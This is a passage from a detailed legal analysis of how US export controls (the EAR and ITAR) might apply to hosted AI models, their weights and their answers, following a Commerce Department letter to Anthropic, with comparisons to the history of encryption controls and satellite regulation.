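However, Lutnick's letter named the models and did not single out their weights. Mayer Brown observes that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition lists "models" among the forms of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters are very unlikely to have meant chatbots. Harvard Law Review adds that Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software because Fable 5 was so widely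 available.

If the item is the weights, the government still has to show that a user receives them. If it is the whole running service, access is easier to prove, but it is much less clear that the EAR cover the service.

### Access as a release

People who used Fable 5 received answers but never saw its weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. On that test, a conversation with a model is even further from a release than an unopened file on a shared drive, because the user cannot open the weights.

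BIS had also addressed a very similar question about ordinary software. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that, under these and other opinions, a company could let foreigners use commercial or dual-use software hosted on an American server without exporting anything, provided that they could not download the software and did not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds a 2011 opinion to the other two and notes that companies have relied widely on all three and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026.

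An advisory opinion is only an agency's reading of its own rules, which the agency can change. But Commerce announced no change. It left the opinions in place and wrote privately to one company, so other companies that host software could not know whether the old position still protected them.

The opinions cover hosting only if the user receives no controlled technology. That condition matters more for AI models than for accounting software, because a model could include controlled technology in an answer. However, that would be a reason to control particular answers, and Lutnick's letter did not identify any.

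The most promising reply open to Commerce is that access amounts to handing over the model if it lets a rival copy the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek query its models in bulk to train their own. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Hoefer cautions that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody in government raised the issue with it.

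Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by pointing out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code. A company may give a foreign engineer in the United States a complete copy of a compiled program without making a deemed export, even though the engineer could, with enough work, reconstruct much of the source code. By the same reasoning, access to a model through a chat window should not count as a release just because a user could distill the model.

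The comparison has limits because the exclusion applies only inside the United States, and a company that sends object code to Paris has exported it. But distillation is a weak argument for two other reasons. A distilled model has its own weights, so the rival gains some of the original's abilities without receiving the item that the EAR cover. Distillation also requires a huge number of answers, so it could justify restrictions on an account that sends millions of prompts, but hardly on one of Legion's developers in Canada who asks for help with some code.

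The third premise depends on the second. The deemed-export rule treats a release to a foreign person in the United States as an export, so for Anthropic's users the dispute is over whether any release happened.

### A license requirement for the whole world

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for the order, § 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

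The government can partly answer this, because the regulation also covers diversion. An intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in France, and a provider that cannot tell where its users come from would not notice. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk. But the fear of diversion is a poor reason to cut off Britain's AI Security Institute.

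The other ground was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of section 1758 of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had first identified the models as such a technology through the required interagency and public process. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

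The order had not gone through an interagency review, and Kessler testified in July that none was necessary. Although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Kessler may well be right about a letter under § 744.22(b), but that does not show that Commerce had identified hosted models, or these two in particular, as an emerging technology under section 1758. Commerce could point to its 2018 notice, which named AI as a candidate, but that is only the first step in identifying an emerging technology.

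Neither ground helps if the second premise fails. Both give Commerce power over exports, reexports and transfers, but a power to license exports does not establish what counts as an export. Phillips-Robins (2026) raises this objection first in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, arguing that there was no export to restrict.

Sanctions law comes closer to covering services. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already extend to some cloud-based services. But that statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. It is also doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, that Commerce could rely on Treasury's reading of a different law. Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the authority granted by both statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic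 customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

On June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework behind the government's position "facially plausible" but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. The text of the regulations and BIS's own opinions better support the view that it is not. Commerce could probably change that by issuing a new rule that clearly defines remote use as an export, if a court agreed that ECRA gives it that authority.

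Anthropic turned its models off even though the transactions that HEAL Security lists are the standard ones in the EAR, such as sending the model abroad or releasing it. A company that trusted the cloud opinions could have said that it was doing neither and kept its models on. But it would have been relying on an untested argument, and if that argument failed, it could have lost its business and its executives could possibly have gone to prison. Commerce also plainly meant to cover ordinary use. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's second letter as permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5, which would make no sense if access had never needed permission.

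The letter worked even though its legal basis was unsettled. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review process in the June executive order.

### Three people and the same model

Suppose a French engineer living in Boston on a work visa used Fable 5 in her browser. Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic needed a license to give her access. If the government's theory is correct, each session was an export of the model to France, even though neither she nor the servers left the United States. Under the cloud opinions, there was no export, because she received no code and no controlled technology. If she became a permanent resident, her French citizenship would no longer matter, because the EAR would not treat her as a foreign person.

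Now suppose Anthropic hires her to work directly on the model's weights. This is the government's strongest case. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and according to the Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology. Anthropic could argue that weights resemble object code and so fall outside the deemed-export rule, but BIS classified them as technology when it wrote 4E091. The timing of the release is less obvious. If potential access does not count, the export happens when she opens or copies the weights, not when she gets permission to do so.

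Unlike 4E091, the June letter had no waiver for employees until Lutnick added one for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein points out that a control on employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A court would also have been more likely to uphold that control than any other part of the order. Today an employee who was subject to it can work on the weights without a license, unless BIS sends another letter.

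An American who uses Fable 5 on a trip to Paris is not a foreign person, so a release to her cannot be a deemed export. But the ordinary definition of an export depends on where an item goes, so sending something to an American in France is still an export. Reuters reported that the letter covered "destinations worldwide" as well as foreign nationals. If access transfers the model, Anthropic needed a license for her too, and to comply it would have had to check its users' locations as well as their passports.

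Anthropic, however, described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would leave her free to use the model. Under the cloud opinions she could also use it, for the simpler reason that nothing controlled goes to Paris. If she carried a copy of the weights there on a laptop, she would be exporting them under any interpretation, though as EAR99 technology they would not normally need a license for France.

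### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clearer authority by amending ECRA so that export controls can cover remote access as well as physical shipments and transfers. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarizes the House version as covering a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item subject to US jurisdiction.

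The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The last recorded step was the Senate's referral of the bill to the Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee. Both bills will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

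The two versions might treat hosted models differently. The House text is broad enough to cover unlisted items, so Commerce could argue that it applies to anyone who uses a model whose weights are in the United States. A court would still have to accept that prompting a model counts as accessing its weights. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act* describes the Senate bill as covering foreign use of rented cloud infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce Control List. Weights are no longer on that list, and a person chatting with a model is not renting infrastructure in the usual sense, so the Senate version would probably not cover the June case.

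Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this authority now. An unpassed bill is only weak evidence of existing law, because members may vote for one simply to settle a doubt. The cloud opinions are better evidence because they show how the agency understood its powers for 17 years.

### The November rule on remote use of chips

BIS addressed remote access in November 2026, but for chips rather than hosted models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in data centers outside China, which the 2009 and 2014 opinions allowed. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the new rule is meant to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments.

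The main provision, § 744.24, took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

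BIS thus did not have to call remote access an export. The company that ships the chips is still the exporter, and the remote customer only affects whether the shipment needs a license. Lutnick had no comparable shipment to rely on in his letter to Anthropic.

The rule's treatment of chips that are already installed is more unusual. A change in their use can trigger the license requirement even if the data center's operator had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. Companies can dispute those claims in public comments until January 19, 2027.

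Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote access without overturning it. A data center in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for training now has a licensing problem. The rule does not make it an export for an American provider to answer a foreign user's prompts, and BIS did not say when it issued the rule whether it still believes what Lutnick assumed in his June letter.

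## Models and their answers under the arms regulations

The EAR probably do not treat a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The ITAR could apply to such use more easily, because they cover services as well as items. A company may need the State Department's approval to help a foreigner operate a weapon even if it sends nothing abroad. But the ITAR cover only items on the US Munitions List and related information and services, and no entry on the list names a general-purpose model. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which Mayer Brown describes as a Commerce Department directive, implies that officials also considered the models to be off the Munitions List, since the EAR do not cover items on it.

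A model's answer that explains how to build a listed weapon could fall under the ITAR even if the model itself does not.

### How an item becomes a defense article

The State Department decides what goes on the list, with the Defense Department's agreement. A company first looks through the list's 21 categories for an entry that describes its product. Some entries describe a product by what it is or does. For example, eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes "fire control systems" with no further condition. Other entries cover only things "specially designed" for a listed weapon or purpose, such as guidance systems for missiles.

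The definition of that phrase, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, first catches a great deal and then lets much of it go. Software is caught if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the entry, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. The second test would catch a word processor on a warship. Software is then released if any of several exceptions applies, and these are the most relevant to models:

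- it matches the function, performance and form of software used with an unlisted product that is already in production;
- its developer knew it would be used with both listed and unlisted products;
- its developer made it as general-purpose software, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

A company can use the last two exceptions only if it has documents from the time of development to support them, such as marketing plans or contracts. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an interim rule from January of that year, added certain specially designed fluids to the list. State explained that "specially designed" excludes a general-purpose fluid that the military later chooses to use.

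An item that matches no entry on the list can still become a defense article under § 120.3 of the State Department's *22 CFR Part 120*. State may designate an item that has "equivalent performance capabilities" to something on the list, or one that provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" great enough to justify control. Until State writes an entry for the item, the director of its Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy can place it in Category XXI, a catch-all. State regards its arms export controls as a foreign affairs function, so it need not invite public comment first. Its regulations also exclude these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court.

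Companies normally classify their own products. If they are in doubt, they can file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department. A comment recorded in the department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* describes this as the only official way to settle the matter. State consults the Defense and Commerce departments and considers the product's form, function, performance and history. When considering Category XXI, it also looks at the controls other countries impose. The company should get a preliminary response within 10 working days. If it has no final answer after 45 days, it can ask State to expedite the request.

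### What the 2025 revisions added

The State Department revised the list in 2025 without adding AI models, model weights or machine learning. The closest changes in its August final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), concern vehicles. One clarifies that military ground vehicles are on the list whether a person or a computer drives them. Another adds uncrewed underwater vessels that weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles.

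The underwater vessels are a useful precedent for general-purpose models because State knew they had civilian uses. Companies and researchers had told it that some map the seabed or work for the oil and gas industry. State replied that the vessels still provide a critical military advantage, and that it wanted to control any that a buyer could easily turn into a weapon after the sale. It then created a license exemption for vessels of up to 8,000 pounds on temporary trips abroad for research, infrastructure work or search and rescue.

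State could likewise list a model for its military abilities and exempt civilian uses. The exemption would be much harder to enforce, because a provider would have to work out what millions of users were doing, whereas an exporter can keep track of a four-ton submarine and must get it back.

### A base model and two military versions

Suppose a provider sells a general-purpose base model, tunes one copy to help engineers with a missile, and prepares another for a classified government network.

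The base model matches no entry, though a few come close. Category XVI covers tools that simulate nuclear detonations or their effects, even if nobody specially designed them to do so. The base model could perhaps write such a simulation on request, but the tool would then be the program it wrote, just as a compiler does not become a nuclear simulator when a physicist uses it to build one. If an army connects the base model to a weapon, the model becomes software for use with a defense article, and the provider must rely on one of the exceptions. The exception for general-purpose software should apply if the provider kept its records. A provider that had military customers in mind from the start could use the exception for products with both listed and unlisted uses.

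The base model is not a defense article today, but State can designate it as one under § 120.3 if it provides a critical intelligence advantage. A model that can find and exploit flaws in most software could plausibly meet that test, and officials feared something close to this about Mythos. The best argument against designation would be that foreign models have the same capability. State would also have to consider that neither the Wassenaar control list nor the European one covers model weights.

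The missile version is much more likely to qualify as technical data, which under the ITAR includes software "directly related" to a defense article. The definition of software covers algorithms and application programs, so weights tuned to adjust one missile's guidance, together with the code that runs them, probably qualify. The law firm writing in JD Supra reaches a similar conclusion about AI that identifies targets or guides weapons, and argues that the case for control gets stronger the more deeply the AI is built into the weapon.

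The tuned weights might also qualify as a defense article because of what they contain. The ITAR definition includes items that "reveal technical data" about listed weapons. *AI and Intellectual Property*, from the barristers' chambers 3PB, takes the view that under British law a model is controlled technology only if it meets a listed specification or conveys information needed for controlled items. A provider could apply the second test by questioning the model. If it outputs the missile's guidance tolerances, the weights contain technical data. If it doesn't, the weights may still contain the figures, and someone with a copy could try many other ways to extract them.

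A less obvious case is a model tuned to diagnose faults in both fighter and airliner engines. The exception for mixed uses could keep the software off the list, at least under entries that use the phrase "specially designed". The exception would not cover the fighter's maintenance data, which stays under the ITAR if the model can repeat it. SIPRI suggests looking at how a developer selected and labeled its training data, since these choices often show what the model is for.

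Whether preparing a model for a classified network makes it a defense article depends on what the provider changes. Installing the ordinary weights on a secure server does not turn the provider's commercial copy into a defense article. If the provider tunes the model on classified documents and the government classifies the result, the new weights fall under Category XVII, which covers classified articles that no other entry describes.

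An unclassified version could still fall under Category XI if the provider specially designed it for intelligence work on intercepted signals. The State Department (2026) wrote in an August notice that some exporters might have misread that entry as excluding certain intelligence-analytics software that "has been and remains controlled".

Category XI also covers electronic systems still in development that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 2015 or later. A lawyer could argue that a model and the servers it runs on are such a system. But the entry excludes systems that the contract identifies as for both civil and military use, so a provider can avoid this entry by getting that wording into the contract.

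### What a provider would have to do

A provider might not have to register with the State Department if its only defense article were a set of unclassified weights that counted as technical data, because companies that produce only unclassified technical data are exempt. But State considers license applications only from registered companies, so a provider that wants foreign customers or foreign engineers on the project would still have to register.

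The ITAR's rules on foreign staff are stricter than the EAR's. Showing technical data to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen or now has permanent residency. The EAR treats an engineer who was born in China and is now only a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Under the ITAR, giving her access to the weights would be an export to both Canada and China, and State generally refuses licenses for China.

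A provider could store the weights abroad without a license if they were unclassified technical data, protected by end-to-end encryption that met federal standards, and kept out of the countries the ITAR restrict. It could keep an encrypted backup in Frankfurt, for example, but would need approval to run the model there for German customers, because decrypting technical data outside the United States counts as releasing it.

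The ITAR also have no minimum-content exemption. Under the EAR, a foreign product can usually be sold to another country without an American license if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, often up to 25 percent. A defense article stays under the ITAR however small a part of the product it is. If a German company built an American model classified as a defense article into its shipping software, it would need the State Department's permission to sell the software to a Brazilian port, even if the model accounted for only 2 percent of the price.

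The rules on defense services would make hosted access much harder to offer, because performing such a service for a foreign person counts as an export. The provider's engineers would need the State Department's approval to help a foreign ministry use the missile version, even over a video call. If the model provides the help instead, the provider is arguably still performing the service, because it runs the model and has agreed to answer the ministry's questions. On that reading, the ITAR would apply even if the weights stayed in Virginia.

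Safety testing would also become harder. The ITAR already cover some biological agents modified for military use and related technical data. Lawfare warns that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponize anthrax may raise an ITAR problem. To test whether a model can provide such dangerous information, a provider has to try to make the model produce it, and the provider's best testers may not be Americans.

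### What happened to communications satellites

The United States has already put one largely commercial industry under the ITAR and later removed most of it. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and American companies helped investigate. Many in Congress believed this help could improve China's missiles, so Congress moved commercial communications satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's, starting in March 1999. A law signed in January 2013 allowed the president to reverse the move, and most of these satellites returned to the EAR in 2014.

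American manufacturers did badly in the meantime, but it is unclear how much the ITAR was responsible. Demand for satellites fell when the telecommunications boom collapsed soon after the 1999 change, and European manufacturers were growing more competitive with help from their governments. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change a country's market share.

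The best evidence against the ITAR is that a European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites as "ITAR-free" and sold some for launch on Chinese rockets. Foreign buyers evidently valued avoiding the American rules enough for a competitor to design satellites that the rules didn't cover. That supports the claim that American companies lost some sales because of the ITAR, though it doesn't show how many.

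A model provider could lose foreign customers faster than a satellite maker could, since a business may need only days to switch to another hosted model. But a satellite buyer in 2005 could find a comparable product in Europe, while a customer who needs the best model may have no foreign alternative.

The return to the EAR was also incomplete. Under Category XV, helping a foreigner fit a satellite to a rocket or investigate a failed launch is still a defense service, no matter who made the satellite and even if the helper uses no technical data. State gave up most of its control over satellites but still regulates the kind of help that had worried Congress.

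### When an answer is technical data

Technical data includes information required to build or operate a listed weapon, classified information about defense articles, and information under an invention secrecy order. It excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, basic descriptions of what a weapon does, and information in the public domain. The definition therefore excludes an explanation of how radar works, but it may cover instructions for building a component of a particular military radar.

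The Just Security article's comparison of a model's answer to a leaked schematic works because the definition does not depend on who or what wrote the information. Its writers, from the Law Reform Institute, also tested whether current models can produce such information.

The researchers worked with an expert who used to analyze commodity jurisdiction requests for the State Department. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers questions covering several categories of the Munitions List, and assessed whether the answers would likely count as technical data. The questions were straightforward and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards with jailbreaks or other tricks. In at least one category, each model produced information that was likely controlled.

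The institute did not disclose which categories it tested, because it did not want to give readers a guide to evading the ITAR. Its article also does not name the four developers. The article describes the result as a proof of concept and acknowledges that nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct.

The result is good evidence that the problem exists, since the models needed no special persuasion. But it is little help in estimating how common the problem is, because a model that gave one controlled answer in a hundred attempts would count the same as one that gave ninety. Outsiders also cannot check the expert's judgments, including the important one that the information was not already public.

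### Objections to the leaked-schematic argument

Much of the information a model can provide comes from public sources, and repeating public information does not violate the ITAR. Just Security raises several objections to this argument. One is that a private answer to one user is not a publication, which is true but doesn't matter if the information was already in a library book. Another is that the ITAR recognize only certain routes into the public domain, such as bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences. Websites are not on the list, so a provider can't safely assume that all the online material its model was trained on qualifies.

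The most convincing reply is that models can combine public facts into something new. Suppose five published papers each describe one property of a radar component, and a model uses them to work out a complete design that nobody has published. A human engineer who did the same work could have created technical data, and nothing in the definition supports treating the model's design differently.

It is also debatable who exports the answer. The user abroad is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. This makes sense when one company does both, but it is less obvious when a provider supplies a model to another business, which builds its own service and chooses its own customers. The provider then has more control over the model's answers but knows less about the users than the business does.

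Civil liability is strict, so a provider could be liable even if it did not know what its model had told a user. Lack of knowledge would help it against a criminal charge, which requires a willful violation. If a popular model gives 100 million answers a day and one in a million discloses technical data to a foreign person without a license, the provider commits 100 violations a day. At the maximum civil penalty of $1,271,078 each, it would owe about $127 million a day. The State Department would be very unlikely to seek such a sum, but providers currently have to rely on its restraint.

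The strongest objection to comparing a model's answer with a leaked schematic is that engineers have usually checked the schematic, while the answer may be wrong in ways the user can't see. Information is hard to describe as "required" to make a working component if it would produce a useless one. But if a design has only one wrong dimension, a competent team may find the mistake in testing and still save months of work. The institute's test doesn't settle this point because it did not verify the answers.

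The argument is a strong reading of the regulations, but no provider could comply fully. To classify an answer correctly, a provider would need to know its technical content, whether anyone had published it, and the user's location and nationality. Experts can spend hours on such a judgment, and users can lie. Blocking every question about aerospace or electronics would avoid violations but make the model useless to many legitimate engineers. Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive technologies rather than demand perfect compliance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment may also protect some outputs. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

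### Answers as technology under the EAR

The same theory applies under the EAR, where the equivalent of technical data is "technology". If a model explains a controlled step in making advanced chips, its answer can be technology even though the model's weights are EAR99. BIS's cloud opinions would not protect the provider in that case.

The EAR version would restrict fewer answers in practice. Its exclusion for published information is broader than the ITAR's and includes websites open to the public. Many kinds of technology also need no license for friendly countries. An answer about chipmaking might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The provider would still have to know the user's nationality and location.

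BIS can loosen controls on an item when comparable items are available from foreign sources. A provider might try to use this process if a Chinese model gives the same answers as its own, but Just Security points out that BIS assesses such claims one item at a time, and a model can produce information about thousands of items.

Providers have a better way to manage the risk from their own employees. Staff often use models before the safeguards are finished, and some of those models are more capable than anything the company sells. If a foreign engineer in San Francisco gets controlled information from one of them, the company may have made a deemed export under either set of rules. Universities and defense contractors handle similar risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits, training and audits. A provider can adopt such a plan and log its employees'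 prompts, since it already knows their identities and citizenship.

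## Published code and open weights: the encryption precedent

Until 1996 the Munitions List covered most software that could keep a message secret, and federal prosecutors investigated a programmer, Philip Zimmermann, for publishing such a program online. Since 2000 people have been able to post such code after emailing the government, and today the email is usually unnecessary. Opponents of controls on open weights often cite this history. It shows that the government can give up control of software it once treated as a weapon, but the lawsuits of the period settled less than people often assume.

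### From munition to dual-use item

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign messages, so the State Department treated strong encryption as a defense article, even in ordinary office software. It let some mass-market products move to the Commerce Department's list, mainly those with keys short enough to break.

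In November 1996, President Clinton prepared to move the remaining nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's control with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (The White House, 1996). The order did little to loosen the controls. Commerce could still refuse a license when foreign companies sold comparable products, and the Justice Department gained a vote in license reviews. Clinton also directed Commerce to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any "possible informational value", and therefore not to classify it as technology. That wording supported the government's position in court that it was regulating a tool rather than speech.

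*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), put the transfer into effect on December 30. Exporters generally needed a license for every country except Canada. Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the site kept foreigners out, though printed code remained unrestricted. The administration also wanted companies to build in "key recovery", which would let investigators obtain a spare key. For two years, it let companies export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop such systems.

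In January 2000, the U.S. Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad after a technical review. It also let people post encryption source code if they told the government where to find it.

### What replaced the prohibition

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. ECCN 5A002 covers hardware that uses encryption to keep data confidential, generally with keys longer than 56 bits, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. Few exporters need an individual license, because most products either qualify as mass-market or fall under License Exception ENC. A mass-market product is sold from stock to anyone, can be installed without much help, and has encryption that the user can't easily change.

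| Product | What the exporter normally has to do |
|---|---|
| Public source code with standard encryption | Nothing |
| Public source code with encryption that no recognized standards body has approved | Email its location to BIS and the National Security Agency |
| A phone app sold to the public | Classify it as mass-market, usually without reporting it |
| Ordinary business software that is not mass-market | Classify it under ENC and list it in a yearly report |
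| Sensitive products, such as large network equipment or private source code | File a classification request, wait 30 days, often report sales twice a year, and get a license for some foreign government customers |

License Exception ENC does not cover exports to embargoed countries such as Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps jurisdiction over certain foreign products that companies develop from American encryption exported under ENC.

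The government gave up most of its power to forbid encryption exports, but it still learns what many companies sell and who buys the sensitive products.

### Why the government gave way

By the late 1990s foreign buyers didn't need American encryption. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. American software companies complained that export controls lost them sales without improving security, and a majority of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. The growth of online shopping also gave the government a reason to want strong encryption widely used.

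The lawsuits added pressure. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had challenged the rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits the litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech".

Accounts of the period differ in emphasis. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, who took part in the debate and wrote a history of it, describe the 2000 rules as the result of a long tug of war between the computer industry and the government. Steven Levy's popular book *Crypto* gives Bernstein's case a prominent place. The reform looks more like a response to industry pressure than to the case, because the court's ruling concerned source code, while the new policy also freed finished commercial products. The litigation probably better explains why Commerce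 also freed public source code.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Philip Karn, a programmer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether the ITAR covered Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption methods. State replied that the book was not covered. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and State classified it as a defense article.

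Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing State's classification of the disk. He could still hear Karn's constitutional claims, and he assumed for those claims that source code was speech. But he found that State was regulating the disk because it made encryption easier, not because of any ideas on it. The government therefore had to meet only the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and go no further than necessary. Karn argued that the control was futile because the code was already available abroad, but Richey left that question to the President. After Commerce took over encryption export controls, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back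 to the lower court in *Karn v. Department of State* to consider the new rules.

Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the source code, a paper on the method and instructions in English, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him 2 to 1. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The majority found it unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the President, and faced no review in court.

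The judges called their holding narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in discussing it.

The opinion is no longer law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so a larger panel could rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court returned the case to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge held that he lacked standing to challenge them.

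Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a license for an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should consider the code's function when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back because the Commerce Department had changed the rules. *Junger* is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it concerns source code, and the court never decided whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

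### Technical data and gun files

Stagg, a New York law firm, later wanted to present unclassified technical information it had gathered from public sources, and challenged the State Department's power under the ITAR to require approval first. In 2016 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued, citing the possible danger to national security. No ruling in the case struck the requirement down.

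Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files in 2013 for making a plastic pistol with a 3D printer. The State Department told it to take them down until the department had decided whether they were technical data. The company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal 2 to 1. The majority relied on the risk to national security and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. Its reasoning could apply to model weights, because publishing them under a temporary order would also have permanent effects.

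The government settled with the company in 2018, but several states sued to stop the files from going online. In 2020 the government moved export control of most civilian guns from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under a special rule, such files now stay subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready for a machine to make a gun or its frame or receiver. BIS can therefore control a file that is already public because of what a machine can do with it. No court has fully tested the rule under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit lifted an order against the transfer in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer.

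### When weights count as published

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified software or technology as "published" if the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Encryption software and files for making guns are exceptions, and BIS could add another for model weights by changing the rule.

Weights that anyone can download and share meet this definition. Asking for a name on the download page matters little, but if the provider decides who gets a copy, the weights are not available to the public. Many open-weight licenses also contain conditions. A ban on sharing the file restricts its distribution, unlike a ban on using the model to make weapons. It is unclear how well a provider could enforce a sharing ban. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) raises the possibility that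 copyright doesn't protect weights, since no person writes them. The ban might then bind only people who had agreed to the license, and § 734.7 does not settle whether such a limited ban counts as a restriction on distribution.

The definition also covers material sent to foreign co-authors or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends to make it public once accepted for publication. The listed forms include a "computer-readable dataset", so a provider might rely on this provision to share weights before release.

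A hosted model that anyone can use for a fee is harder to classify as published. The fee is no obstacle under the current text, which includes subscriptions open to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information. The older rules were stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* gave the example of a manual that cost $500 to publish and sold for $15,000, which did not count as published because the price was above the cost of reproducing and distributing it. Under today's wording, a provider could sell copies of its weights and still count as publishing them, provided that anyone could buy a copy and pass it on. But subscribers to a hosted model buy its answers and don't receive the weights, so the weights remain unpublished however many subscribers there are.

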